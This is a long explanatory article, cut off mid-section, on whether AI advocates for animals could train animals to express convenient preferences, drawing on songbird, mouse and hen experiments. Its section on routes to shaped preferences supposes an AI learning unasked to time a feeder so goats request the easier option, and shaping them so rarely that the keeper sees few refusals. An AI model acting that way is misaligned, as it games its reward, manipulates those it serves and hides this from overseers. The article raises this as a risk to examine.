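# Could an AI that speaks for animals train them to want what is convenient?

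## What does it mean for an AI to speak for an animal?

An AI advocate for animals is a system that interprets an animal's signals and acts or speaks on the animal's behalf. A signal is any call, gesture, movement or button press that the system interprets as information about the animal. The animal is the advocate's principal, a term from law and economics for the one an advocate acts for. Parts of such a system already exist. Biologists use machine learning to sort the calls of birds and whales, and some dog owners give their pets buttons that play recorded words. César Rodríguez-Garavito of New York University expects AI could eventually bring animals' perspectives into policy and legal decisions, according to *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026).

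An AI that speaks for animals may also hand out food, play sounds or decide which requests reach a keeper, and each of these can teach an animal to signal differently. The AI could therefore perhaps lead animals to express preferences that are easy to satisfy. No published study appears to have tested a system that both interprets what animals want and learns from how satisfied they seem. The evidence comes instead from experiments on animal learning, wild animals that live near people, AI systems with human users, and machines that already offer animals choices.

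### The loop between an animal and its advocate

The animal and the advocate affect each other in a cycle:

1. The animal gives a signal.
2. The AI interprets the signal, for instance as a request to go outside.
3. A person or a machine acts on the interpretation, or decides not to.
4. The animal experiences the result, which may be an open door, a handful of grain or nothing at all.
5. That experience makes the animal more or less likely to give the same signal again.

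The last step makes an advocate different from a measuring instrument, because it can change the behavior the AI is interpreting. An animal that gets food after a certain call will tend to call that way more often, whatever the call meant before, and the AI then has to interpret the changed call. Research tools that only record and label sounds cover the first two steps, but the feedback loop closes as soon as somebody acts on the labels in a way the animal can notice.

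Human clients are in a similar loop. A lawyer who prefers quick settlements may well influence what a client asks for. But the client can read the letter sent in her name, object that it misstates her wishes, and hire another lawyer. An animal can't do any of this. It can stop signalling or walk away, but the advocate interprets that too, perhaps as contentment. Small children are in a similar position, but a relative or a judge can check their advocate against what people generally know about children. Someone checking an animal's advocate may have little to go on besides the same AI's interpretation.

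### Two buttons in a goat barn

Suppose a keeper has a herd of goats in a barn with a fenced yard. The barn wall has two large buttons, one for "yard" and one for "stay in". An AI records the presses, listens to the bleating, and sends the keeper a short report every morning on what the goats want. The keeper usually follows the report. The AI also controls a feeder that drops grain beside the buttons.

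When the goats stay in, nobody has to check the fence or round up the herd before dark. "Stay in" is therefore a convenient preference, meaning an expressed preference that takes the advocate, its operator or the keeper little money or effort to satisfy. Suppose the feeder often drops grain just after the goats press "stay in" and seldom after they press "yard". They will probably start pressing "stay in" more. The keeper will then read that the goats prefer the barn, based on an accurate record of their presses.

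A single button press is a signal. The expressed preference is what the goats appear to be asking for through their presses and other choices, here a day in the barn. The underlying preference is what they are motivated to get or avoid, as shown across several independent tests. One could watch where they walk when the door is open and the feeder is off, or measure how hard they push against a weighted gate to reach the yard. In the example, the expressed preference has changed, but more button presses will not show whether the underlying preference has changed too. Showing that either has changed requires a baseline, meaning the preferences the goats have, or would have, without the advocate's influence.

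Convenience by itself proves nothing. Goats tend to dislike rain, and on a wet morning "stay in" may be exactly what they want.

The words on the buttons are there for the keeper. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes research by Federico Rossano of the University of California San Diego on dogs with word buttons. Many of the dogs responded appropriately to the words, such as by looking to the door at "outside", whether their owner or a stranger pressed the button. Critics answer that this does not tell us what the words mean to the dog. Similarly, a goat that has learned to press "stay in" may take the button to mean something closer to "grain".

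### How results change behaviour

Psychologists have standard names for most of the processes that could occur in the barn. "Playback" is a term from biology, and "lure" is an ordinary word used here in a slightly narrower sense.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A result that makes the preceding behaviour more frequent | A hen pecks a disc more often once pecking brings grain. |
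| Punishment | A result that makes the preceding behaviour less frequent | A cow stops touching a fence after it gives her a shock. |
| Shaping | Changing behaviour step by step by rewarding or punishing successive versions of it | A trainer gives a dolphin fish for small leaps, then only for higher ones. |
| Extinction | The fading of a learned behaviour after its reward stops | A dog gradually gives up begging when the scraps stop coming. |
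| Habituation | The fading of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence | Deer beside a road stop looking up at passing cars. |
| Lure | Food, sound or another stimulus that draws an animal to a place or an action | A bucket of oats brings a horse into a trailer. |
| Playback | Broadcasting recorded or synthetic animal sounds to animals | A robin flies towards a loudspeaker that is playing a rival's song. |

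Whether something rewards or punishes an animal depends on its effect, regardless of what anyone intended. A keeper who shouts at a bleating goat may be rewarding the bleating if the goat wanted company. Relief is also a reward, so if pressing something stops an unpleasant noise, the animal presses it more often. Much of this happens without a trainer. Young zebra finches, like human infants, rely on reinforcement from their caregivers to learn complex vocalizations, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *The Birds and the Babies* (2026).

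Extinction, in which an animal stops doing something that goes unrewarded, matters even for an advocate that never hands out food. If pressing "yard" never opens the door, the goats will eventually stop pressing it. The AI may then report that they have lost interest in the yard, but nobody could tell from the presses alone whether they had lost interest or given up.

Playback began as a way to find out what a call means to animals. Pilcher describes how Laela Sayigh's team at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution identified 20 new whistles that several dolphins shared, played recorded sounds underwater, and watched the response from drones. Playing sounds through a loudspeaker can also lure animals.

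### What AI can do with animal signals in late 2026

AI is best at putting calls into categories that people have already defined. The most general tool is NatureLM-audio, which Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024) presented as the first audio-language foundation model for bioacoustics, the study of animal sound. It was developed by the Earth Species Project, which works on decoding animal communication. The model combines a sound encoder with a large language model, so a researcher can supply a recording and ask about it in plain English. Its abilities, according to the Earth Species Project's *NatureLM-audio* page, include detecting animal sounds, identifying the species, call type and life stage, and counting individuals.

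In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.1 of the model on an established set of tasks. It named the call type correctly in 88% of cases and the life stage in 75%, while two general-purpose audio models scored below 8% on both. It got the number of individuals right in only 50% of cases, a little worse than the general-purpose models. They then built a wider benchmark that includes measuring a sound's pitch, counting calls, following the order of events in a long recording and recognising a new call type from a few examples. Existing models did poorly on most of these tasks, and training on a large new dataset improved results in all the task groups. None of the groups tests whether a model can tell what an animal wants.

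Other systems try to identify which animal is calling. *Detection, communication, and individual identification with deep audio embeddings* applies neural networks to the calls of North Atlantic right whales. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025) come closer to studying what animals want. In *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, they used an algorithm to sort the contact calls of seven species of hoofed animals by whether the situation was pleasant or unpleasant. The algorithm was right 89% of the time, or 84% after correction for the unequal size of the two groups. This would be useful in the goat barn, but limited, because recognising an unhappy bleat does not reveal whether the goat wants the yard, its kid or a drink of water.

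AI can also produce calls. *Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation* (Deng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a written description of a behaviour into a matching sound for six species, including goats. A separate classifier recognised the intended type in 40.5% of the artificial goat calls, against 83% of real ones. For zebra finches, the figures were 76% and 86%. No animal heard these sounds, so the results don't show how a goat would react. One model has already exchanged calls with live zebra finches, according to Earth Species Project's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

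Translating wants in general is harder. Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and colleagues tested whether neural networks could group sounds by meaning, using toddlers who could not yet talk because one can at least partly tell what a toddler's sound is for. The children were recorded when they were in distress, calling a parent or asking for food. The networks grouped the sounds better than a conventional acoustic method did, but they still put different messages together and separated similar ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study uses babies to find why AI fails to truly understand* reports that human listeners heard urgency rise over a series of calls, which none of the models captured. The sample was small, and the result does not prove that decoding is impossible, as Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026) notes. But it is evidence against inferring meaning from acoustic similarity alone,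 and an AI advocate that did so would start the loop with a guess about what the animal wants.

More recordings do not remove the difficulty. The model in *Dolph2Vec* (2026) learned from about 180,000 whistles, collected over five years from one group of dolphins, but the function of whistles other than the name-like "signature" ones is still unknown. Researchers have studied chimpanzees for 65 years, but playback experiments have assessed the meaning of fewer than half of their call types, according to *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*.

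The strongest positive result comes from an experiment that tested whether zebra finches themselves group calls by meaning. Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, has helped to identify roughly 11 call types in the species, including calls for hunger, danger and social conflict. Greenwood (2026), in *AI could help humans "talk" to birds*, reports that the finches confused calls with similar meanings more often than calls that merely sounded alike. The human categories therefore seem to match distinctions the birds make. This supports the interpreting step of the loop for one well-studied species and a short list of meanings, but it does not yet let anyone ask a finch which of two cages it prefers.

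Several field biologists doubt that translation is the right aim. Stephanie King, who co-leads a dolphin research project at the University of Bristol, considers talk of "cracking" animal language misleading, and the elephant researcher Joyce Poole called the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* reports that Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews said the hype had outpaced the science. If they are right, the more immediate danger may be an AI advocate that sounds far more certain than its interpretations justify. The keeper would have little reason to doubt a fluent sentence about what the goats want.

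### Three routes to a shaped preference

The goats' shift towards "stay in" could come about in three ways, which differ in who, if anyone, intends it.

An operator, such as the keeper or a company that runs the barn, may order the training by telling the AI to release grain after an animal presses "stay in". A patient person with a bucket could do the same, but an AI can watch every press, all day, in many barns at once. Rodríguez-Garavito warns of this sort of use when he says that people could employ AI to lure or manipulate animals for entertainment or exploitation. His programme has published an ethical framework for animal communication technologies.

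The AI may instead learn through training to shape the goats' requests. Many AI systems improve through training feedback, the score or reaction from which a system learns which outputs to repeat. Suppose the AI in the barn scores well whenever the keeper grants a request and the goats then seem calm, and the keeper grants "stay in" more readily than "yard". If the AI tries different feeder timings, it could find one that produces more "stay in" presses and keep it because the score went up, even though nobody asked it to. Whether this would happen depends on what the score counts and over how long a period.

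Repeated retraining could produce the shift without anyone, including the AI, planning it. Developers regularly replace a model with one that has learned from newer recordings. In its annual report, the Earth Species Project describes such a cycle, with field projects generating new data that improve the general models over time. Biologists who only record animals in the field do not reward them for calling in a particular way, so that cycle gives little cause for worry. A similar cycle in the barn might. Say the AI easily recognises one loud bleat and takes it to mean "stay in", and the feeder drops grain after every clear reading to encourage clear answers. The goats then bleat that way more often. The next model learns from recordings full of loud bleats and recognises them even more easily, so the feeder drops grain more often.

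This kind of drift moves towards whatever the system can most easily interpret and reward, which need not be what suits the keeper. The two match only if something links them, such as developers training the system only on requests that the keeper granted. Drift can also combine with the keeper's own choices. A keeper may notice that the goats have asked for the yard less and less since the last update, like the change, and leave the feeder as it is.

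## How far can rewards, noise and playback change an animal's signals?

In the goat barn, a machine changes the animals' signals by controlling what happens after each one. Psychologists have trained animals to press levers for most of a century, so there is little doubt that this works for button presses. Calls and songs are a harder test because many animals produce them with little or no learning. An AI advocate that listened to the animals it speaks for would depend on these sounds. The most exact measurements come from experiments on caged songbirds, in which a computer responds to a single note within a fraction of a second.

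### Moving one note of a song

A male zebra finch learns one song when young and normally keeps it for life. Experimenters can still push part of it up or down in pitch. They use a closed loop, in which the bird's own singing triggers the feedback:

1. A microphone records a finch that lives alone in a soundproofed box.
2. A small neural network, trained on sorted examples of song, detects one chosen syllable shortly after it begins.
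3. The program measures the syllable's pitch in a window of 16 milliseconds.
4. If the pitch is on the wrong side of a threshold, a loudspeaker plays a burst of white noise, a loud hiss. Otherwise nothing happens.
5. Every night or morning, the experimenters reset the threshold according to the previous day's pitches, often to their median.

The last step makes this procedure shaping in the strict sense. Without it, a bird could escape the noise with one small adjustment. Because the threshold is set at the median, about half of yesterday's notes would set off the noise today, so the bird has to keep adjusting its notes.

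Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, trained 18 finches in this way. All of them shifted their pitch away from the noise over the days of training, yet nine set off more noise in the evening than in the morning because their pitch also followed a daily rhythm. Even before training, the birds' pitch fell by about half a standard deviation (the usual spread of a bird's own pitch) between morning and evening and rose again overnight. Training shifted it away from the noise by only about 0.2 standard deviations a day. Someone with a single day of recordings could have concluded that half the birds were learning the wrong thing. The goats' daily routine could hide a slow drift towards "stay in" in the same way.

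The researchers explain the birds' progress with a model that divides the pitch of each note into three parts: a random variation *ε*, a learned shift *b*, and everything else, including the daily rhythm. After each note the learned shift changes as follows:

new *b* = (1 − *δ*) × old *b* + *α* × *R* × *ε*

Here *R* is the reward, which depends on whether the noise played, and *α* is the learning rate. When a random variation doesn't trigger the noise, later notes therefore shift slightly towards it. The leak *δ* pulls the song back towards the version the bird learned when young. The pull grows as the song moves away from that version, so the shift eventually levels off. On a scale from the first day's threshold (0) to the last day's (1), the real birds finished at 0.89 on average and the simulated ones at 0.86. A simpler model without the daily rhythm and other fluctuations reached only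 0.63.

Once the noise stops, a hearing finch goes back to its old pitch. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird*, Zai, Stepien and colleagues (2024) found that 18 such birds kept 91% of the shift in the first two hours and almost none of it by the fifth day. Time alone did not undo the training, because eight other birds that could not sing for about five days, while a tube in an air sac let their breath leak out, still had 89% of the shift when they got their voices back. Four days of singing then brought it down to 30%. Recovery was less reliable for duration than for pitch, as birds trained to lengthen or shorten a syllable did not reliably return to its original length.

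A finch can return to its old pitch because it remembers a song and can hear how far it has strayed. A goat probably has no remembered pattern of button presses to return to. If grain from the feeder had trained it to press "stay in", it would lose the habit only through extinction, after the grain stopped, or because some other reward outweighed it.

### When the same event is a reward for one bird and a punishment for another

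Brief darkness can also shift the pitch of a note. In *Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias*, Zai, Cavé-Lopez and colleagues (2020) used the same loop but switched off the light in the box for 100 to 500 milliseconds instead of playing noise. Hearing finches shifted their pitch away from the notes that brought darkness, by 0.08 standard deviations a day. Surgically deafened finches shifted towards those notes, by 0.19 standard deviations a day, and nine out of ten moved in that direction. In later recovery experiments, one deaf bird moved its pitch by 3.5 standard deviations within a week, and the eight deaf birds trained with the light still had the whole shift five days after the training ended.

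To test whether deaf birds simply like the dark, the researchers kept two of them in dim light and turned an extra lamp on instead. Both birds shifted towards the notes that lit the lamp, and did so faster than the others had shifted towards darkness. For two more deaf birds, the researchers turned the light off after a random half of their target syllables, whatever the pitch. These two sang about half as much as before, whereas deaf birds that could control the light sang about 25% more.

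The researchers concluded that the deaf birds wanted their singing to have some effect. They expressed this as a bonus *M* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the light stays on after a given version of the note, so versions that turn the light off more reliably have a larger bonus. A hearing bird always gets an effect from singing, because it hears itself, so its bonus is the same for every version and it avoids the mild nuisance of darkness. Curiosity explains the results less well. A bird that sought only information about the light would vary its notes evenly and trigger darkness half the time, but the deaf birds triggered it 57% of the time.

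An animal's choices may not be requests. A goat alone in a bare barn might press a button just to make something happen. An event's appeal can also depend on the setting. In one experiment, finches shifted their song away from versions that triggered a noise, but the same noise attracted them to a perch.

All of this work concerns a very small part of an animal's behaviour. The finches changed their pitch mainly within about 10 milliseconds of the moment the program measured, and other features of the syllable stayed much the same. *Hacking vocal learning with deep learning* (O'Gorman, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of what researchers know about song learning comes from one fixed kind of disturbance to one simple kind of syllable. Better software is widening the range. *Real-Time Segmentation and Classification of Birdsong Syllables for Learning Experiments* presents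 Moove, a program that labels syllables while the bird is still singing them. Its developers used it to train one Bengalese finch to change the order of its syllables. This supports the last step of the loop between an animal and its advocate, in which results change signals. It doesn't show that the song expressed a want before training or a different one afterwards.

### Teaching zoo birds a wild song

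A conservation programme in Australia has replaced a bird's whole song, a larger change than moving a note, without food rewards or noise. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes this work with the regent honeyeater, of which fewer than 250 remain in the wild. Zoos breed the species for release, but most released birds fail to establish a breeding territory or pair with a wild mate.

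Their song may be part of the problem. Young males learn by copying older ones, but the zoo population descends from hand-raised nestlings taken from the wild in 1995. Keepers have put the young males together in a crèche ever since, partly because their fathers become aggressive before nesting again. The young birds seem to have learned from one another. As adults they sing something like a juvenile's warbling, which matches no wild song.

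The researchers wanted the zoo males to sing the "typical Blue Mountains" song, then the most common one in the area where the birds would be released. Only two zoo males, both of wild origin, sang it. The team tested five kinds of tutoring and a control over three breeding seasons, and revised the plan each year after seeing the results.

| Group | Seasons | Young males per aviary | Source of the song | Did the group's songs match the wild song? |
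|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2020–21 | 9 | None | No |
| Playback, large group | 2020–21 | 9 | Recordings | No |
| Live tutor, large group | 2020–21 | 13 | One wild male | No |
| Playback, small groups | 2021–22 | 4 or 5 | Recordings | No |
| Live tutor and playback, small groups | 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 4 or 5 | One adult male and recordings | Yes |
| Live tutors, small groups | 2022–23 | 4 or 5 | Two zoo-bred males that had learned the song | Yes |

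Loudspeakers played the songs of 25 wild males from sunrise to sunset, about once every 25 seconds at the busiest times of day, and the team doubled the rate in the second season. Males that heard only recordings developed more complex songs than untutored zoo birds, but none learned the wild song.

Live tutors did better once the groups were small. Eight males learned the song in the second season, and four of them became tutors in the third, when another 19 males learned it. By the end, 32 males sang songs that a statistical comparison could not distinguish from the wild song. They made up 42% of the zoos' males. (The two original singers and the yearly counts add up to only 29, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

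The design can't fully separate the effects of live tutors and small groups from other differences, though both seem decisive. The tutor in the large group arrived late, when the oldest of his pupils had gone two and a half months without a tutor. The groups also lived in two different zoos and several types of aviary. Still, the researchers' observations fit their explanation. Practising juveniles overwhelmed the lone tutor in the large group, while tutors with only a few pupils could more easily dominate places such as the feeders, where they performed the head bobs and bill snaps that accompany the song.

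For an advocate, the programme's most important feature may be that its pupils went on to teach others. Someone who changes a socially learned signal in one generation may not have to change it again in the next. The old zoo song had lasted since the 1990s in much the same way, although nobody had set out to teach it.

The females' preferences complicate this success. In an earlier study, Appleby and colleagues had found that zoo-bred females preferred the familiar songs of zoo-bred males to the unfamiliar songs of wild ones. A practical way of raising chicks had changed the males' signal, and the females preferred the changed version. This preference concerns mates rather than requests to a keeper, but it is closer to the worry about convenient preferences than any shift in pitch. Young females shared the aviaries during the new programme and heard the same tutoring, but the researchers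 did not test whether it changed their song preferences.

Meanwhile, since 2020, a clipped version with half the syllables has effectively replaced the full Blue Mountains song in the wild. Only the zoo birds still sing the full song. Zoo males that sing it might at first find it harder to attract wild females used to the clipped version. The researchers still chose to teach the full song, because they reasoned that the clipped version may be a symptom of the population's decline and that a breeding programme can't keep changing what it teaches as the wild song erodes. Their baseline is a defensible human choice, based on how wild birds used to sing.

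Playback from loudspeakers alone can change the songs that wild Savannah sparrows learn. In a 2018 field experiment by Mennill and colleagues, young sparrows learned distinctive foreign songs from speakers in the area where they had hatched, even though they could have copied the live adults singing around them. These sparrows migrate and return to breed near where they hatched. *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations* (Williams, 2021) describes the result as a notable exception, because such experiments usually take place in laboratories.

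The contrast with the honeyeaters has no settled explanation. Species differ, and a wild fledgling lives differently from a young bird in an aviary full of other beginners. Williams notes that, across studies, young birds learn more, and more accurately, from live tutors than from sound alone, and that the same is true of crude models that play a song when the bird interacts with them. Zebra finches, unlike some other species, also need to interact with a tutor, according to a New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) account of research on virtual tutors. If interaction makes the difference, a machine that responds to an animal could teach it signals that it would not learn from a recording.

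### Cages that train their occupants

The experiments above needed people to set thresholds or move tutors between aviaries. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS*, built a cage that trains the mouse living in it. HABITS stands for "home-cage assisted behavioral innovation and testing system". Each cage costs less than $100 in materials and contains lights, buzzers and up to three spouts. In a typical task, the mouse hears a low or high tone and must lick the left or right spout. A correct lick brings a drop of water, and a wrong one brings noise and an eight-second wait. The mouse gets all its water from the spouts, and the cage gives it some free if it has earned none for several hours.

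The researchers built more than a hundred of these cages and used 302 mice, some of which lived in them for over three months. On the tone task, mice in the cages completed about 980 trials a day, compared with 611 for mice that people brought in for daily sessions of one to three hours. The mice in the cages needed more trials to learn the task, roughly 10,200 compared with 6,800, but slightly fewer days. They also kept a healthier weight.

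In most of these tasks, the cage ran a training course that the experimenters had written in advance. In some, a machine-teaching algorithm chose each trial instead. Machine teaching is the reverse of machine learning, in that the program is given the lesson and searches for the examples that will teach it fastest.

1. After each choice, it updates a simple statistical model of the mouse. The model predicts the next lick from factors such as the current sound, the previous sound, the previous choice and reward, and any general liking for one side. The weights on these factors are an estimate of the mouse's current strategy.
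2. It compares them with target weights, which the experimenters have set to represent a mouse that follows the rule.
3. It predicts how each available trial would change the mouse's weights, and presents the trial that should bring them closest to the target.

In the last stage, the algorithm picks the trial with the lowest value of *γ*²*T*₁ − 2*γT*₂, where *γ* is an assumed learning rate, *T*₁ measures how likely the mouse is to get the trial wrong, and *T*₂ measures how directly the expected change in strategy leads to the target. It therefore favors trials that the mouse can probably manage and that correct what it is doing wrong.

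The gains depended on the task. In a difficult memory task, where mice had to compare two rates of clicking, all seven mice with the algorithm reached the required standard. Only five of the eight mice given random trials did so within 60 days, and the mice with the algorithm needed significantly fewer trials. The algorithm tended to start with easy trials and add harder ones, though nobody had programmed it to. On the simpler tone task, it reduced the mice's preference for one side during training, but mice learned no faster with it than with random trials or a standard method for correcting that preference, and final scores were similar. In a third experiment, where the rule changed from the direction of a sound to its pitch, mice with the algorithm learned the new rule faster and stopped following the old one sooner.

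The procedure doesn't require the target to be good for the mouse. An operator could set it to "presses 'stay in' whatever the weather" and let the algorithm work out the lessons. But the results suggest that the operator wouldn't need the algorithm for this. Choosing one button over another is an easy lesson, and the algorithm saved no time on easy lessons. It would be more useful to someone who wanted an animal to follow a complicated pattern, such as asking for the yard only at hours when the keeper is free.

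### Training without understanding the pupil

A program could know even less about its pupil and still teach it. Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, modelled a teacher that sees only a list of successes and failures and decides how hard the next task should be. The pupil is a simulated learner that must carry out a sequence of actions in the right order, like a dog that has to roll over, fetch and then sit. At each step it acts correctly with probability

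*σ*(*q* + *ε*)

where *ε* is its inborn tendency to do the right thing, *q* is what it has learned so far, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Before training, *q* is zero. If the pupil starts with a 15% chance at each step, it will complete a five-step sequence about once in 13,000 attempts. A teacher that rewards only the full sequence would wait a very long time.

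A teacher can train a sequence of steps by rewarding the first step, then the first two, and so on. In the simulations, this worked well until the next step became too unlikely. When the chance of each step was below about 15%, a teacher that only ever raised the difficulty failed completely. The pupil kept doing what had earned a reward before, got nothing, and began to lose the earlier steps as well, because extinction weakened them faster than reward strengthened them.

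The successful teacher raised the difficulty when the pupil was doing well, kept it the same while the pupil was still improving, and lowered it when performance began to fall. These three rules did nearly as well as a far more elaborate planning program and also trained neural networks to follow a simulated scent trail. The researchers suggest uses in animal laboratories but have tested the method only on simulated learners, so it is still unknown how much it would help with a real animal.

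The model implies that an AI advocate could lead a goat through a long series of small changes without being able to interpret a single bleat, as long as it went back a step whenever the goat began to give up. The goat would then refuse very rarely, so the advocate's record would contain few refusals that could alert the keeper.

### A model that answers finches

The recordings in the honeyeater aviaries played regardless of what the young birds did. In *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches*, James, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) developed a system that responds to the birds. They first collected more than 1,000 hours of exchanges between female zebra finches. Each bird's call rate and call structure were related to her partner's. The birds also adjusted their calls rapidly and were selective about which calls they answered.

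The researchers then developed ZF-AIM, a generative audio model that exchanges calls with a live bird in real time. With ZF-AIM, the birds called much as they do with another finch and varied their calls in similar ways. Ordinary playback, which did not respond to the birds, did not have this effect. The researchers also disabled parts of the model and found that the timing of its replies and the structure of its calls contributed in different ways. *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other*, an earlier account by James, Hoffman and colleagues, reports that removing the model's ability to vary its sounds made the exchanges less natural, even though it still replied to the birds.

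ZF-AIM shows that an AI can take part in an animal's communication closely enough to influence it from one call to the next. It did this by drawing out normal behaviour, and James and colleagues do not describe the birds as acquiring anything new. Their summaries cover behaviour during the exchanges and mention no later test, so we have no evidence on whether any change outlasted the session. The model also had no information about what a finch wanted and no power to grant it. An advocate would need both, which would give it a stronger means of changing the bird than conversation alone.

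### What limits the change

How much a signal can change depends heavily on whether the animal learns it or is born with it, though less than biologists once assumed. Female zebra finches don't sing and their calls are innate, but James and colleagues found those calls surprisingly adaptable. The Max Planck Society's *A familiar voice shapes how zebra finches hear and respond* reports that finches of both sexes are born with the contact calls they use to keep in touch, but can adjust when they reply. An advocate that relied on innate calls could therefore still shape how animals use them. A hunger call might sound the same while the animal learned to give it more often, or only when a particular person was in the barn.

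An animal's age also affects how much its song can change. Regent honeyeaters probably fix their songs in the first year, so the zoo had to reach them as juveniles. Zebra finches also memorise a song early, although an adult's pitch can still shift for as long as the noise continues. Williams contrasts such species with canaries, which add new material every breeding season, and mockingbirds, which can copy a sound almost immediately. The same playback might therefore change one species' song for life and another's for only a season. In species that learn early, a mistake by an advocate during the sensitive period could be very hard to undo.

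An animal's body and senses also limit what training can do. Some birds struggle to sing fast trills that span a wide range of pitch, and no reward schedule would remove that difficulty. In the HABITS cages, none of the mice that had to tell green light from blue succeeded, because mice are insensitive to the difference. Of the 284 mice that Yu and colleagues list by task, 200 learned their task.

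The effect of playback also tends to fade. *Social familiarity strengthens neural and vocal responses to conspecific calls* reports that male zebra finches answered recorded calls less often over four days, which looks like habituation, though they still answered a familiar cage-mate's calls more often and more quickly than a stranger's. Playback has sometimes changed where wild birds settle and mate. But food and water stay rewarding for longer because the animal keeps needing them, and the mice in the cages went on working for their water for months. In the goat barn, the feeder would probably change the animals' signals more than any loudspeaker could.

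## Does training change what an animal wants, or only what it shows?

A 75-millisecond burst of noise made finches change their song but attracted them to a perch. Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, used the noise in two experiments with adult males that lived alone in a box. In one, the noise followed low-pitched versions of a chosen syllable, and all five birds raised the pitch, by an average of 8.8 hertz a day. In the other, the noise sounded when a bird landed on one of two perches and then about twice a second for as long as it stayed. The birds spent 86% of their perching time on the noisy perch. When the experimenters moved the noise to the other perch, the birds followed it and spent 93% of their time there.

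The birds avoided a perch that triggered a strobe light, spending 74% of their time on the other one. But when low notes triggered the strobe, the birds' pitch did not detectably change. Five birds may have been too few to reveal a small effect, since Zai and colleagues found that hearing finches shifted their pitch very slightly away from notes that triggered brief darkness.

An AI advocate that could hear the finches' song but not see where they perched would conclude that they disliked the noise and didn't mind the strobe. It might then switch off the noise and leave the strobe running, which is the opposite of what the finches chose by where they perched. It could make this mistake even if it measured pitch perfectly, because the mistake is to treat a change in song as a request.

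Murdoch and colleagues think that the brain uses separate signals to learn song and movement. A singing finch probably hears noise over a syllable as a wrong note, while silence may mean isolation and danger to a social bird choosing a perch. The birds preferred the noisy perch whether or not they were singing. All of them were alone, however, and a finch with company might care less about the noise.

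### What a hen has lived with

Experience can also change where an animal chooses to go, even if nobody rewards the choice. The idea of asking farm animals what they prefer goes back to W.H. Thorpe, an animal behaviour researcher who sat on a British farm animal welfare committee in the 1960s. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) recounts his example. In 1964, people captured a group of African buffalo in Kenya, kept them in pens and then released them in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into the paddocks. Thorpe thought it fair to let such animals compare the two ways of living, since they had experienced both. But the park was new to them, so they may have chosen the pens because they were familiar.

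The same difficulty appeared in one of the first experiments of this kind. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) first gave hens free access to a battery cage and a large indoor pen, and found no preference between them. She then used a T-shaped passage where hens could turn one way for five minutes in a cage or the other way for five minutes in an outdoor run. Hens that had been living outside consistently chose the run. Hens from battery cages tended to choose the cage at first, but according to Fraser and Matthews, they came to prefer the run after spending just a few minutes in it.

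The hens' wants may not have changed. They may have wanted space or grass all along but not known that the run offered it. How quickly their choices changed favours this explanation. Slower changes are harder to interpret. Sows that lived for three weeks with a choice of floors at first strongly preferred concrete, which they were used to, over metal and plastic. The preference weakened over the weeks, perhaps because the sows needed time to become confident walking and lying on the other surfaces. The preferences of the zoo-bred honeyeater females for the familiar songs of zoo-bred males might also have changed with more experience, but nobody has tested this.

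For an advocate, the caged hens are troubling because their first choice suited the farmer, though nobody had trained them to make it. An AI that gave the choice only to caged hens, and only once, would accurately report that they chose the cage. The feeder could cause something similar in the goat barn. If grain has kept the goats pressing "stay in" all winter, the yard will be unfamiliar to them by spring, and they may sometimes press "stay in" for that reason.

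### Food that an animal met when hungry

Experience can also change how much an animal values something familiar. Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spence Behmer showed this with locusts, as the University of Oxford describes in *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006). The locusts received peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry. Later they behaved as if peppermint was better. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed.

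Pompilio and Kacelnik did a more detailed experiment with starlings. Each bird learned about two signals separately, one when it was hungry and the other after it had eaten. Pecking at either brought food after a delay. When the delays were equal, the birds strongly preferred the signal they had met when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. The researchers then raised the delay for the favoured signal in steps to 17.5 seconds, while keeping the other at 10 seconds. The preference weakened as the delay grew, but the birds became indifferent only at 17.5 seconds. They weren't confused about the delays. According to the Oxford account, a starling may choose an option it "knows" is slower.

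Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) review this work in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* and report the same pattern in pigeons and fish. They argue that an animal gives each option a value while learning about it, and that a later choice only expresses that value. Two other results, both from starlings, fit this view. The birds preferred signals for food that had usually taken more flights to get, even when they no longer had to make the flights. They also valued a signal more if it had been the better of two in the place where they learned about it. For example, they valued a 10-second wait more if they had met it alongside a 20-second wait than alongside a 5-second one.

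An operator could use this effect without rewarding any button presses. The keeper might bring the goats into the barn for hay when they were hungry, and give them the same hay in the yard only after they had eaten. If goats learn as starlings do, they could come to prefer the barn. The press records would contain no evidence of training, because grain had never followed a press. Unlike goats trained to press a button, these goats would prefer the barn itself, so their preference might persist if they were asked in a different way. However, the experiments concerned sources of food, and nobody seems to have shown the same effect for places to live.

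### Steering a choice between equal options

A person or program that controls rewards can bias a choice between two options even if both offer the same number of rewards. The best demonstration comes from a competition with human participants, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Researchers would compete to get people to choose one particular option as often as possible. Each participant would choose between two options 100 times and learn after each choice whether it had won a reward. Entrants could decide when the rewards were available, but had to allot exactly 25 to each option.

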